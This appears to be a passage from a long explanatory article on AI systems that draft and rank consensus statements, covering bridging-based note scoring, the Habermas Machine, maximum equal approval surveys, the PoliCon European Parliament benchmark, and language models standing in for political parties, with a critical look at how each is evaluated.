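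$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n .$$

Here $\mu$ is an overall average, $i_u$ measures how generously the user rates, and $f_u f_n$ is the part of the rating due to the user and the note having similar or opposite viewpoints. The remaining term, $i_n$, is the note's score. The model estimates all of these numbers from the ratings, so users don't have to state their politics.

Suppose 90 left-leaning and 10 right-leaning users rate two notes. All the left-leaning users and none of the right-leaning ones find the first note helpful, while 80% of each side find the second helpful. The first note has more support overall, 90% against 80%. But if, for simplicity, $\mu$ and $i_u$ are zero and the two sides have viewpoints of 1 and −1, the second note scores higher, 0.8 against 0.5.

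In this simplified version, a note's score is the average of the two sides' approval rates, regardless of how many people on each side voted. Enthusiasm on one side can therefore make up for weak support on the other. A note with 90% approval from one side and 50% from the other scores 0.70, higher than the 0.65 for a note with 65% from both. The company also requires $f_n$ to be between −0.5 and 0.5, which excludes the most one-sided notes. The company represents a viewpoint as a single number to avoid overfitting, so a group that disagrees with the rest on some other dimension gets no separate protection.

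Chooi and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Slaughter and others that found this approach reduces the spread of misinformation and engagement with it. That is good evidence that the notes are useful, but it doesn't show that the score measures compromise. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) notes that nobody has formally characterised what bridging-based ranking guarantees. It also cites simulations in which a coordinated 5–20% of raters could suppress helpful notes.

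### Ranking drafts by predicted agreement

Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, had a language model write the statements as well. The researchers, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, recruited 3,211 people in the UK and put them into 746 small groups. After training, the system worked as follows:

1. Four or five people each write a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the speed limit on roads.
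2. The language model reads the opinions and drafts 16 statements.
3. A second model, called a reward model, predicts how strongly each person would agree with each draft, based on that person's written opinion.
4. A formula combines the predictions, and the draft with the highest score goes to the group.
5. The group's members rate the draft for agreement and for quality, each on a seven-point scale.

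The formula in the fourth step comes from the same family as the α-fair rules, but it uses predicted agreement $u_i$ instead of gains:

$$W_\alpha = \left( \frac{u_1^{1-\alpha} + \dots + u_n^{1-\alpha}}{n} \right)^{1/(1-\alpha)} .$$

It again ranks drafts by the average when α is 0, by the product when α is 1 (where the geometric mean replaces the formula), and by the minimum when α is infinite. On the carbon-tax ratings, the top-ranked drafts are E, B and C respectively.

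In the experiment, however, the choice of rule made no reliable difference to either the average agreement or the lowest. Bakker and colleagues note that ranking drafts by the average had already raised the agreement of the strongest dissenters. The rules can pick different drafts only when some people prefer one draft and others prefer another, and the choice of rule matters most when those differences are large, as they are with E. A model trained to write consensus statements probably produces few drafts that divide people so sharply. The result is therefore weak evidence about which rule to use for a list of rival policies.

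The main version of the system used the average. In more than 70% of comparisons, people preferred its statements to those the same underlying model wrote from only instructions or a few examples. Most of that advantage came from training the model on statements that people had rated highly. Choosing the best of 16 drafts also helped, but its estimated effect was less than a third as large.

Participants also rated the opinions that other members of their group had written. They rated their favourite AI statement above their favourite human opinion 65% of the time. This is a fairly easy test for the AI, because the human authors were stating their own views and weren't trying to write a consensus. The rounds in which the group initially disagreed are more informative. In 41% of them, all members at least somewhat agreed with the same AI statement.

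To check whether statements were popular just because they were well written, whatever the group thought, the researchers generated some without using the opinions of one or two members, and didn't tell the group. The members left out agreed with these statements about half a point less than the others did on the seven-point scale, but rated their quality about the same. The statements therefore did depend on what the group's members had written. Anyone evaluating an AI mediator could easily run the same test.

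### The Habermas Machine

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) developed this system into the Habermas Machine in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They kept the two models but replaced the welfare formula with an election. A later essay, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, explains that adding up scores relies on comparing how strongly different people feel and may reward participants who exaggerate.

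The first model drafts 16 statements, the reward model predicts how each member would rank them, and the Schulze rule picks a winner. The system repeats this until it has four winners. The members then rank those four themselves, and the Schulze rule picks one. Next, each member privately writes a critique of the winning statement, and the system uses the critiques to produce revised statements, which the group ranks in the same way. Finally, the members choose between the original winner and the revised one. A majority can impose a statement on a minority under the Schulze rule.

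The experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK. To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each the mediator. The mediators were trained and promised a bonus for each statement that their group preferred to the machine's. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. Its statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but participants still agreed with them more when the researchers controlled for length.

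The human mediators were not professionals, so the comparison doesn't show whether the machine would beat a skilled diplomat. A group of 155 outside raters also judged the two kinds of statement and found the machine's clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view. Their ratings showed no statistically significant difference in how fairly the statements summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority's view. The machine's 56% is therefore weak evidence that it treats minorities better than a human mediator does.

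In a separate analysis, the researchers measured how much weight the group statements gave to minorities. They used another model to turn each opinion and group statement into a list of numbers, then placed the texts on a line from "agree" to "disagree". They treated the group statement as a weighted average of the majority's and minority's positions. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average. Their weight was 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones, so the critiques gave them more influence than their share of the group. Chooi and colleagues object that this holds only on average, and that a mediator should give minorities a guarantee in every discussion.

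The critiques also made the statements more popular. In three sets of experiments, participants preferred the revised statement to the original 64–68% of the time. To test whether they preferred it simply because they had put more work into it, the researchers had 50 groups write critiques and then compare statements that used them with statements that ignored them. The groups still ranked the statements that used their critiques higher.

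Tessler and colleagues also tested whether people changed their minds. They measured *group agreement* as the gap between the percentages on each side of the question, so a group split four to one scores 60. Agreement rose by about eight points on average. In one set of groups, the share that was unanimous rose from 23% to 39%. In 75 other groups, members read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator, and agreement didn't change, so mediation seems to have had an effect beyond exposing people to other views. Whether the mediator is an AI or a human may not matter much, since an exploratory analysis found similar convergence when a human mediator's statement won.

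The researchers replicated their own results in a virtual citizens' assembly in April and May 2023. Its 200 participants were representative of the UK population and discussed nine questions on topics including immigration, Brexit and climate change. They agreed with the group statements about as much as participants in the earlier experiments had, and agreement within the groups rose again.

Critics question what such ratings prove. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) argues that participants' rankings can't show whether a group reasoned its way to common ground or merely found the same wording acceptable. The shift in people's own positions is some evidence that they reasoned their way there, but it doesn't show that they engaged with each other's reasons. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's objection that Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher after whom the machine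 is named, never made consensus the aim of deliberation. The paper adds that participants must be able to trace and contest how a system represents their contributions, which endorsement ratings don't measure.

Another limitation is that at most five people discussed a question in the Habermas Machine experiments. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well various language models summarise 1,000 opinions at a time. Every model represented people less well if they considered their opinion a minority view. The Habermas Machine might do better, because it also uses people's critiques and votes. Still, its favourable result for minorities in small groups may not carry over to a whole town.

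### Maximum equal approval

The Habermas Machine's ratings come from the people whose opinions it was given, but an AI assistant answering a political question can't consult everyone who might read the answer. Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, proposed judging such answers by surveying people on each side of the issue. An answer is neutral if the same percentage of people on each side would say it fairly includes their view, and that percentage is as high as possible. Stray called this *maximum equal approval*.

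Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, turned the idea into a formal definition and tested it. Let $s_1(y)$ and $s_2(y)$ be the two sides' approval of an answer $y$, and let $F$ be the Pareto frontier of possible answers. The maximum equal approval answer is

$$y^* = \arg\min_{y \in F} \; |\, s_1(y) - s_2(y) \,| .$$

The choice must be limited to the frontier, because an answer that both sides hate can also have equal approval. Suppose the frontier is a continuous curve that includes some answers one side likes more and some the other side likes more. Along it, one side's approval rises as the other's falls, so the two are equal at exactly one point. That point is also the maximin choice, because moving away from it in either direction lowers one side's approval below the shared level. Minimising the ratio between the two scores instead of the difference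 gives the same answer.

When the list of answers is short, these rules can select different ones. Suppose one answer scores 0.90 with the first side and 0.60 with the second, while another scores 0.58 and 0.65. Neither dominates the other. The difference rule selects the second answer because its gap is only 0.07, even though this lowers the first side's score by 0.32 and raises the second's by only 0.05. Maximin selects the first answer because its lowest score is 0.60 instead of 0.58. In cases like this, maximin seems better, since few people would give up so much approval just to make the scores more equal.

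Stray and colleagues say the definition extends to more than two sides. One natural version would choose the efficient proposal with the smallest gap between its highest and lowest ratings. On the carbon-tax list, that is C, with a gap of 2 points compared with 23 for B. But the definition doesn't account for the fallback. If Z rated having no deal at 50, C would still win, even though Z rates C at only 48.

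Stray and colleagues chose 20 US issues that are mainly about values, including abortion, gun control and a carbon tax. For each, they picked a standard survey question that divides people into two sides. They then took or adapted ten questions per issue from Reddit, with wording that ranged from neutral to strongly for or against.

Every question received eight responses of about 150 words each, for a total of 1,600 responses. Five were default answers, one each from Grok 4.1, Llama Maverick, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5.4 also wrote the other three, which were an argument for each side and a *balanced* response. It opened by acknowledging several perspectives, gave each side one paragraph of equal length, and closed with the trade-offs without choosing a side. The researchers varied which side came first.

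The 7,434 participants each saw one response on each of four issues, without knowing which model wrote it. They stated their own position and then rated their agreement with seven statements, such as "This AI response is fair". The resulting dataset, PARETO, contains 208,152 ratings. The main results use answers to "I approve of this AI response", on a scale where "strongly disagree" counts as 0, "neither agree nor disagree" as 0.5 and "strongly agree" as 1. A score of 0.68 therefore means a level of agreement a little below "agree" (0.75), not that 68% of people approved.

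| Response | Conservative side's average approval | Liberal side's average approval | Share of issues where it was the most equal efficient response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced (GPT) | 0.68 | 0.69 | 60% |
| Claude default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 10% |
| Gemini default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 15% |
| GPT default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15% |
| Grok default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0% |
| Llama default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0% |
| Conservative argument (GPT) | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0% |
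| Liberal argument (GPT) | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0% |

The balanced response was on the observed frontier for 17 of the 20 issues, and was the most equal response on the frontier for 12. The conservative argument was on the frontier just as often, because it was usually the conservative side's favourite, and no response can dominate a side's sole favourite. By contrast, the two sides approved of Grok's default almost equally on average, but it was on the frontier for only one issue, because other responses were usually better for both sides.

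On every issue, at least one response scored above 0.60 with both sides. This is encouraging, although some small differences on a single issue may be due to chance. Each kind of response received about 186 evaluations per issue, or roughly 93 from each side if the sides were equal in size. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, a side's average has a standard error of about 0.03, so a response could easily join or leave the frontier on one issue if the researchers repeated the survey. The averages over 20 issues are much more reliable.

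People gave the highest ratings to responses that argued for their own side. On average, each side's approval of the balanced response was about 0.06, or 8%, lower. Stray and colleagues take this as a sign that people with strong views might still use a balanced AI system. However, the participants rated single answers in a paid survey rather than choosing between assistants over weeks of use.

The average obscures some large drops in approval. Conservatives' approval fell by 26% on abortion, and liberals' by 14% on moving money from the police to social services. Stray and colleagues attribute these drops to people who disapproved of any answer that included the other side. One participant wrote of school vouchers that there are "not two sides of this coin". Better drafting can't satisfy someone who objects to hearing the other side, so on such issues an evaluator should report each side's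 drop in approval as well as the gap between their scores.

**Objections to equal approval.** Stray and colleagues consider the legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon's criticism that treating unequal sides equally can preserve an existing injustice. They reply that less powerful groups are often minorities, and that equal approval gives a minority more weight per person than a majority. They also argue that favouring one side would drive the other to different sources, and that people often disagree about which side has more power. The reply about minorities doesn't help a disadvantaged majority. The risk of driving people away is a good reason for equal treatment by an AI assistant that wants users on both sides, but a weaker one for a law, which applies to people whether they trust it or not.

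The number of sides also has to be limited, or answers would become too long. Stray and colleagues suggest a method that finds $k$ representative positions in a population of $n$ people and guarantees representation to every like-minded group of at least $n/k$. With four positions, any like-minded quarter of the population would be represented. Smaller groups might still matter in a negotiation, particularly if they can block the deal.

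An answer can also be popular but false. Stray and colleagues expect people to object to misleading arguments from the other side, which would push answers towards accuracy. They haven't tested this, and people may not object to a false claim that supports their own side.

### What approval of a balanced answer leaves open

The frontier in this study covers only the responses that participants rated. If the researchers had tested a ninth kind of response that scored 0.72 with both sides on every issue, it would have beaten the balanced response on average and removed it from the frontier on many issues. If the existing ratings don't change, adding responses can't return the balanced response to the frontier on issues where another response already dominates it, so the 85% figure can only stay the same or fall.

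The balanced responses could be improved. They all came from one model and one template, and the researchers had turned off the models' extended reasoning. Some participants also complained that the responses were unclear or treated a weak position as equal to a strong one. An evaluator could look for better responses by generating many more versions and testing them on new participants, though each version would need enough raters on both sides.

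A more basic limit is that people can approve of a fair description of both sides without accepting a policy compromise. An answer about a carbon tax can explain that the tax would cut emissions and that rural households might pay more for fuel. Supporters and opponents can both approve of that answer without giving anything up. A legislature still has to set a rate and decide who gets a rebate, and someone may lose money as a result.

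People seem to judge whether an answer is fair separately from whether they approve of it. When participants moved from an answer that took their side to a balanced one, their agreement that it was "fair" fell by no more than 2% on average, while their approval fell by about 8%. Similarly, Tessler and colleagues note that users of the Habermas Machine may endorse a statement because they think the process was fair, even if they don't fully share its view, so their endorsement may reflect a "settled disagreement".

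To use these methods on a draft law or agreement, an evaluator therefore needs to show participants the full terms, including who pays, and ask them to rate both the package and what will happen without it. The evaluator can then calculate each side's gain and apply the fallback and dominance tests. If 70% of Z's members think a summary of proposal E is fair but only 20% would accept E itself, the evaluator should compare the 20% with the fallback.

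## Scoring AI-drafted proposals with models in place of the parties

Stray and colleagues needed 7,434 people to rate 1,600 short answers. A search for a better compromise can produce 1,600 drafts in an afternoon, and no party leader will read them all. Researchers therefore often use a language model in place of each party. They give the model the party's statements on the issue and have it rate every draft, which costs very little.

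Some researchers ask a model to score a draft directly. Others give the model a participant's opinion and measure how likely it would then be to write the draft itself, or measure how close the draft is to a text the participant already likes. Researchers usually check these scores against real people's votes or ratings. For choosing a compromise, this check needs to show that the scores can distinguish between two drafts on the same issue, which is much harder than predicting that a green party will support a climate law.

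### Drafting resolutions for the European Parliament

*PoliCon* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds a test from 2,225 European Parliament records from 2009 to 2022, each containing the issue, the debate, the resolution and the votes. A language model, DeepSeek-R1, summarised each party's position from its speeches. The model under test reads the positions of two, four or six parties and drafts a resolution. Another model, GPT-4o mini, then gives the draft a score from 0 to 9 for each party, where each point stands for ten percentage points of the party's members voting in favour.

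One example concerns falling dairy prices. The Greens hold 50% of the seats, the centre-right EPP and the left-wing GUE/NGL hold 20% each, and the Eurosceptic EFD holds 10%. The judge puts their support for a draft at 50%, 90%, 70% and 30%, so overall support is

$$0.5 \times 50 + 0.2 \times 90 + 0.2 \times 70 + 0.1 \times 30 = 60\% .$$

The draft has enough support for a simple majority but not for two thirds. Under the maximin rule it scores only 3, because that is the lowest score, given by the EFD.

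Zhang and colleagues used five goals and assigned the seats at random. The table gives the results for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which did best on most tasks, and for the simple rule of submitting the largest party's position as the resolution.

| Goal | Measure | Gemini with 2, 4 and 6 parties | Largest party's position with 2, 4 and 6 parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | Share of drafts that pass | 88%, 90%, 90% | 80%, 74%, 73% |
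| Two-thirds majority | Share of drafts that pass | 53%, 57%, 58% | 45%, 37%, 28% |
| Veto | Share that win a majority and at least 60% of one chosen party | 61%, 66%, 70% | 46%, 44%, 44% |
| Worst-off party | Lowest party score, 0–9 | 4.6, 3.9, 3.5 | 2.6, 2.0, 1.7 |
| Total | Average party score, 0–9 | 6.4, 6.6, 6.7 | 5.1, 4.8, 4.8 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 did about as well. The two models passed 87–93% of the simple-majority tasks and 52–63% of the two-thirds tasks, and their worst-off parties scored 3.4 to 4.6. Newer models have replaced all six that Zhang and colleagues tested, so these figures are a poor guide to current models' abilities, though the comparison between goals is more likely to still apply.

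With two parties and a majority vote, the simple rule of copying the larger party already works 80% of the time, so Gemini's 88% is a small improvement. With six parties and a two-thirds requirement, twice as many of Gemini's drafts pass as the rule's.

The worst-off scores suggest that a typical draft leaves at least one party preferring the fallback, so it is not an improvement for everyone. A score of about 4 means that fewer than half of the least supportive party's members would vote for the resolution, and a member who votes for a resolution presumably prefers it to having none.

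Zhang and colleagues also conclude that the models rely on the largest party and fail to unite smaller ones. They compared the largest party's contribution to the vote with that of the other parties and found a ratio of 0.91–0.95 for drafts that passed and 0.58–0.67 for drafts that failed. Some of this gap follows from the parties' seat shares, however. If one party has half the seats and only 20% of its members vote in favour, a simple majority needs 80% support from everyone else, and a two-thirds majority is impossible. Successful drafts will therefore usually have the largest party's support, however good the drafter is at building alliances. A fairer test would measure how often the model found a text that united the smaller parties, using only cases where they could have won together.

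### How far to trust the judge

Zhang and colleagues compared the judge's scores with real votes in about 41,800 cases. The correlation was 0.83, and the errors had a standard deviation of 1.9 points. About 72% of the scores were within 1.9 points of the real vote, and the judge overestimated support slightly more often than it underestimated it.

The correlation probably overstates the judge's accuracy. When DeepSeek-R1 summarised a party's position, its input included how the party had voted. It also had instructions to use phrases such as "fully endorses" for the strongest supporters and "rejects" for opponents. The judge could therefore infer much of the vote from the tone of the summary.

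The tested models' drafts tended to please the parties that had supported the real resolutions, even though the seats were random. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to partisan bias in the models. But the same leak could also explain it, because the instructions limited strong supporters to one minor suggestion each, which may have made their summaries easier to satisfy.

The data has only one final resolution per issue, which is a bigger problem for choosing between drafts. The 0.83 therefore measures how well the judge distinguishes supporters from opponents across many issues, not whether it can predict which of two dairy resolutions the EPP would prefer.

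The scoring formula also makes unpopular drafts look better. It averages the judge's ratings of how well a draft fits the party's position and how feasible it is, although parties often vote against feasible plans. A draft that gets 2 for fit and 8 for feasibility scores 5, which counts as half the party voting in favour.

Zhang and colleagues tested the judge on new drafts by asking 20 people, half with a background in AI and half law students, to score 100 AI-written resolutions. The judge's scores differed from theirs by 1.61 points on average. The people followed the same scoring guide as the judge and read the same kind of summary, so the result shows that the judge applies the guide much as people do, but not whether the parties would vote that way.

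Suppose a judge with an error of 1.9 points rated the carbon-tax proposals, where the error would be 19 points on the scale from 0 to 100. If the errors are independent, B would appear to dominate D only 17% of the time, barely more often than the 12.5% expected if the two proposals were equally good. The judge would detect larger differences much more reliably, correctly finding that X prefers A to C, a gap of 40 points, 93% of the time. A judge like this is useful for throwing out drafts that some party would clearly hate, but the parties themselves need to rate the few that remain.

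### Why noise makes the worst-off party look worse

Random errors mostly cancel out in an average. They don't cancel out in a minimum, because the party with the lowest score is often the one whose score the judge happened to underestimate most. Suppose $n$ parties all have the same true score $\mu$, and the judge's errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. The expected lowest score is then

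$$\mu - c_n \sigma ,$$

where $c_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ standard normal variables. It is 0.56 for two parties, 1.03 for four and 1.27 for six.

| Parties | Expected drop from noise when $\sigma = 1.9$ | Gemini's worst-off score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| 6 | 2.4 | 3.5 |

Noise alone would lower the score by about 1.3 points when the number of parties rises from two to six, and Gemini's score fell by 1.1. Zhang and colleagues say the score falls because it is harder to avoid neglecting someone when there are more parties. That is surely part of the reason, since adding a party to a fixed text can lower the minimum but never raise it. But some of the decline could come from the judge's errors.

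The table shows an extreme case, because real parties rarely have equal scores. If one of two parties truly scores 3 points lower than the other, noise lowers the expected minimum by only 0.2 points. The effect is also smaller if the judge's errors are similar for all parties, for example because it overrates a draft's feasibility for everyone. With a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, the drop for six equal parties is 1.7 points instead of 2.4.

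An evaluator can limit the problem by using two judges. The first identifies the party with the lowest score, and the second supplies that party's score. This removes the bias if the parties' true scores are equal. Otherwise, the first judge will sometimes pick the wrong party, so the result will be slightly too high on average. The ordinary minimum is too low on average, so the two figures give a range for the true value, provided the judges' errors are independent and neither judge is biased overall.

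Choosing the best of many drafts creates the opposite error. If a system writes 16 equally good drafts for one party and keeps the one with the highest score, independent errors of 1.9 points would make that score about 3.4 points too high on average, ignoring the limits of the scale. The chosen draft therefore needs a new rating from a different judge, preferably a person, who was not involved in choosing it.

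### Writing a statement word by word

Blair and Larson (2026), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, use the parties' ratings while a statement is being written. They object that systems like the Habermas Machine apply a fair rule only after a language model has written whole statements. Their system represents each participant with a language model that is given the participant's opinion. A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next *token*, a word or part of a word. Blair and Larson multiply the probabilities that a participant's model assigns to the tokens in a statement. They treat the result, the probability that the model would write the statement, as the participant's rating of it.

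Suppose two participants disagree about energy, and their models give these probabilities to three statements. The numbers are invented.

| Statement | Solar supporter's model | Nuclear supporter's model |
|---|---|---|
| Build solar | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Build nuclear | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Build both | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Blair and Larson's first method produces a lottery over statements instead of a single text. They choose the lottery whose expected ratings have the highest Nash product. In the example, this lottery is a coin toss between "Build solar" and "Build nuclear". Each participant's expected rating is 0.35, so the Nash product is 0.1225, compared with 0.09 for "Build both".

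Such a lottery is always in the *core*, which is a guarantee for groups like the proportional veto core, but with shares of probability instead of shares of the alternatives. A group $S$ out of $n$ participants can block a lottery $p$ if there is another lottery $q$ for which

$$\frac{|S|}{n}\, U_i(q) \ge U_i(p) \text{ for everyone in } S, \text{ with } > \text{ for at least one of them,}$$

where $U_i$ is participant $i$'s expected rating. The left side is what the group would get by controlling only its proportional share of the probability. A lottery is in the core if no group can block it. Always printing "Build solar" is not in the core, because the nuclear supporter could use half the probability to get $0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.3$, which is better than 0.1.

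The proof takes two steps. If $p$ has the highest Nash product, no other lottery can offer percentage changes that add up to more than zero, which means that

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{U_i(q)}{U_i(p)} \le n \quad \text{for every } q .$$

If a group $S$ could block $p$, each of its members would have a ratio of at least $n/|S|$, and at least one would have more. Their ratios alone would then add up to more than $n$, which is impossible.

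The system writes from the lottery by giving each next token the total probability of the statements that continue with it, divided by the total for all statements that are still possible. Blair and Larson prove that this reproduces the lottery exactly. They also tested the lottery on artificial preferences, with three choices at each of four steps. No group could block the lottery, however polarised the participants were, but groups could block both a random choice and the statement with the highest total.

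The guarantee is less attractive for a consensus statement than it sounds. In the energy example, the lottery never selects "Build both", the only statement that looks like a compromise. Longer texts make this worse because each rating is a product of per-token probabilities. If a compromise is 10% less likely per token than a participant's favourite text, its rating from that participant after 50 tokens is only $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%, of the favourite's. When every compromise is rated this low, the best lottery comes close to picking a participant at random and printing what that person would have written. That gives everyone a fair chance, but most people would not call the result common ground.

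Listing every possible text is also impractical, because even with only two options per token, a 50-token text has about $10^{15}$ versions. Blair and Larson suggest choosing whole blocks of tokens at a time, which leaves fewer statements to consider. But the guarantee then covers only those statements, and Blair and Larson prove that the loss in the Nash product has no upper limit if the blocks leave out the texts that everyone likes.

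### Searching for the worst-off participant's best statement

For their experiments on real opinions, Blair and Larson wanted a single statement and used the maximin rule, which selects "Build both" in the energy example. Their most successful method was *beam search*:

1. A model that has read all the opinions suggests likely first tokens.
2. The system works out how well each partial statement fits each participant's model, and scores it by the worst fit.
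3. It keeps the four best partial statements, extends each with likely next tokens, and scores them again.
4. When the statements are complete, it takes the best one, and a model polishes the wording.

A second method looks four tokens ahead before choosing the next one. Blair and Larson explain that a system choosing one token at a time may choose uninformative words because every specific word displeases somebody. By looking ahead, it can find a controversial word followed by a qualification that makes the whole phrase acceptable.

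They scored the results by *perplexity*, which measures how surprising a text is to a model. For participant $i$ and a statement of $L$ tokens with probabilities $\pi_{i,1}, \dots, \pi_{i,L}$, it is

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L} \log \pi_{i,t}\right) .$$

A perplexity of 4 means the participant's model gave the tokens a typical probability of one in four. Each statement's score is its highest perplexity across participants, so lower is better.

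| Method | Worst-case perplexity | Typical probability per token |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 2.87 | 35% |
| Looking four tokens ahead | 4.18 | 24% |
| Best of four complete drafts | 6.35 | 16% |
| Habermas Machine's procedure, using the same model | 9.67 | 10% |
| Habermas Machine's original statement | 15.69 | 6% |

The gap between the first and last rows is not a fair measure of quality, because Llama 3.1 8B both wrote the beam-search statements and stood in for the participants, whereas a different model wrote the Habermas Machine's original statements. A model tends to assign higher probability to text in its own style, and Blair and Larson accept that this may explain the result. The experiment also covered only three questions, with three runs of each method per question.

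A more basic problem is that the researchers scored beam search on the same measure it had optimised. In the appendix to the paper's 2025 version, Blair and Larson describe a better test on five questions. Google's Gemma 2 9B wrote the statements and guided the search. The researchers then scored the statements with Gemma and Llama, and had GPT-4.1 rank the six methods' statements on behalf of each participant. The last column gives the worst rank for any participant, averaged over the runs.

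| Method | Gemma's perplexity | Llama's perplexity | Worst rank out of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 50 drafts | 7.43 | 7.58 | 3.33 |
| Beam search | 7.84 | 10.16 | 5.07 |
| Looking ahead | 8.01 | 8.49 | 5.80 |
| Best of 10 drafts | 9.03 | 7.67 | 4.33 |
| Best of 5 drafts | 9.75 | 7.67 | 5.33 |
| Habermas Machine's procedure | 17.11 | 12.48 | 5.40 |

Beam search comes second on the measure it used for its search, but fifth when Llama scores the statements. Writing 50 drafts and keeping the best one comes first on all three measures. Most of the methods also differ little in their worst ranks. If GPT-4.1 had ranked the six statements at random for four participants, the worst rank would average about 5.2, and only the best of 50 and the best of 10 are clearly better than that.

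Scoring by low perplexity may also favour bland writing. The phrase "we need to address our community's most pressing issues" is easy for most language models to predict, whatever opinion they are given. Beam search produced a statement for 41 residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky, that began with almost exactly that phrase. The statement scored 3.29, much better than the 6.17 for the best of four drafts.

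One remedy is to subtract the likelihood that the same model assigns to the text without the opinion in its prompt. Blair and Larson use this difference in another experiment. When they told a model that the user favoured stricter gun laws, the largest change was at the words "more strict" or "less strict", while an irrelevant sentence about a favourite colour had little effect. They tested only a handful of such sentences, but the difference seems a better basis for a rating than perplexity alone.

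The most useful check compares the model's ratings with people's own. Blair and Larson used data from 42 people who had written their opinions on abortion and then rated five statements from 1 to 5. This tests whether a stand-in can rank several texts on one issue, which the European Parliament data doesn't allow. The correlation improved as the model read more of each person's opinion, but Blair and Larson call it "still somewhat low" even with the full text. They advise treating the statements as material for further discussion instead of binding decisions, which seems right.

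### Compromises as points in a space of meanings

A model can stand in for a party with less computation if it measures how close a draft is to what the party wants, instead of reading the draft as the party would. In *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation*, Briman, Shapiro and Talmon (2025) use software that turns each text into a list of 512 numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. They assume that each participant has an ideal text and prefers whichever text is closer to it. This is the spatial model of politics applied to the meanings of texts instead of to quantities such as tax rates.

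Everyone starts in a coalition of one. In each round, a mediator picks two coalitions and asks a language model for ten sentences that combine their positions. The mediator then proposes the sentence closest to the average of the two positions, weighted by coalition size. In the simplest version, members join the new coalition if the sentence is closer to their ideal than the status quo is. The process ends when one coalition contains a majority.

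In simulations about global warming, the three best mediators needed an average of 4.8 to 5.5 rounds to reach agreement. A mediator that asked for one sentence instead of ten needed 7.5, and one that proposed random sentences needed 41.8. Generating several drafts and choosing the one closest to the middle therefore speeds up agreement, at least among simulated participants whose preferences are defined by the same distance measure. A language model also wrote the participants' ideal sentences, so the experiment contained no human opinions.

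The status quo condition compares the text with the status quo only for the people who join the coalition, so a majority can still settle on a text like proposal E that leaves the others worse off. Some simulations also let "altruistic" participants accept a text further from their ideal than the status quo, so even members of the winning coalition may end up worse off.

Distance between texts is a doubtful measure of political preference. "Raise the carbon tax to help rural families" and "Cut the carbon tax to help rural families" differ by one word, and software that compares general meaning may place them close together. Yet a party that wants one may well prefer the status quo to the other. Briman and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption may not hold in every domain. Before relying on it, an evaluator could check whether the distances match the parties' stated preferences for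 pairs of sentences that differ only in a number or a direction.

### When stand-ins agree too easily

Models that play the parties will also make compromise look easier than it is if they are more alike than the parties themselves. Suppose each model's rating of a carbon-tax proposal is halfway between its party's true rating and the average of all three parties' ratings. E's average is 65, so Z's rating of E rises from 20 to 42.5. With the fallback still at 30, E now looks like an improvement for everyone.

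There is evidence that groups of models lack variety. *Can LLMs deliberate?* analysed 1,980 discussions among groups of five models on topics from citizens' assemblies. Their arguments scored almost as well as those in human discussions on a standard quality index (2.94 against 2.98), but their diversity of perspectives was only 6.5, against 18.8 for people. People's views also moved closer together as they talked, while the models' views moved further apart. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) warns of groups that converge too readily and replace partial agreement with unanimity. Whether models' views converge or diverge may depend on the task, but both papers give reasons to doubt that a group of models will disagree as people do, however well argued the transcript is.

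One response is to train a separate model for each party. Van Mulders, Bogaert and Van den Poel, in *Digital Pantheon*, trained models on the manifestos of three Flemish parties and had them negotiate a coalition agreement on 22 topics. The training taught each model to prefer its party's position to a neutral answer or an opponent's. The researchers compared the result with the agreement the three parties signed in 2019. Across three runs, the real agreement fully contained 9.9% of the simulated provisions and partly contained another 35.9%. Provisions with no source in a manifesto or an opening position matched worst, and 75% of them were absent from the real agreement.

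The 46% result is hard to judge without a baseline. Promises picked at random from the three manifestos might also match the agreement fairly often, since real coalitions build on their manifestos too. The models were trained long after 2019, and their training data may include text about the agreement. A language model also did the matching, and Van Mulders and colleagues have not yet had human experts check a sample of its labels. Still, comparing a simulated deal with a real one is a more demanding test than asking whether the deal sounds plausible.

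*KITA AI* (Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to deal with models that may remember the outcome of a past policy debate. Its system can replay the debate using only web pages from before the decision, then change the facts of the case and check whether the proposals change with them. A model that is reciting what happened will tend to give the same answer to both versions. The paper gives no accuracy figures for these tests.

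KITA AI also treats failure to agree as a result. The system creates stakeholders, each with a demographic background and a set of values, and has them debate policy proposals. An objection must quote the argument it attacks, and a stakeholder who doesn't answer an objection concedes the point. If some objections remain, the system reports the disagreement, the reasons for it and how each position performs under several value systems, including the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. Policymakers then have to weigh those results themselves.

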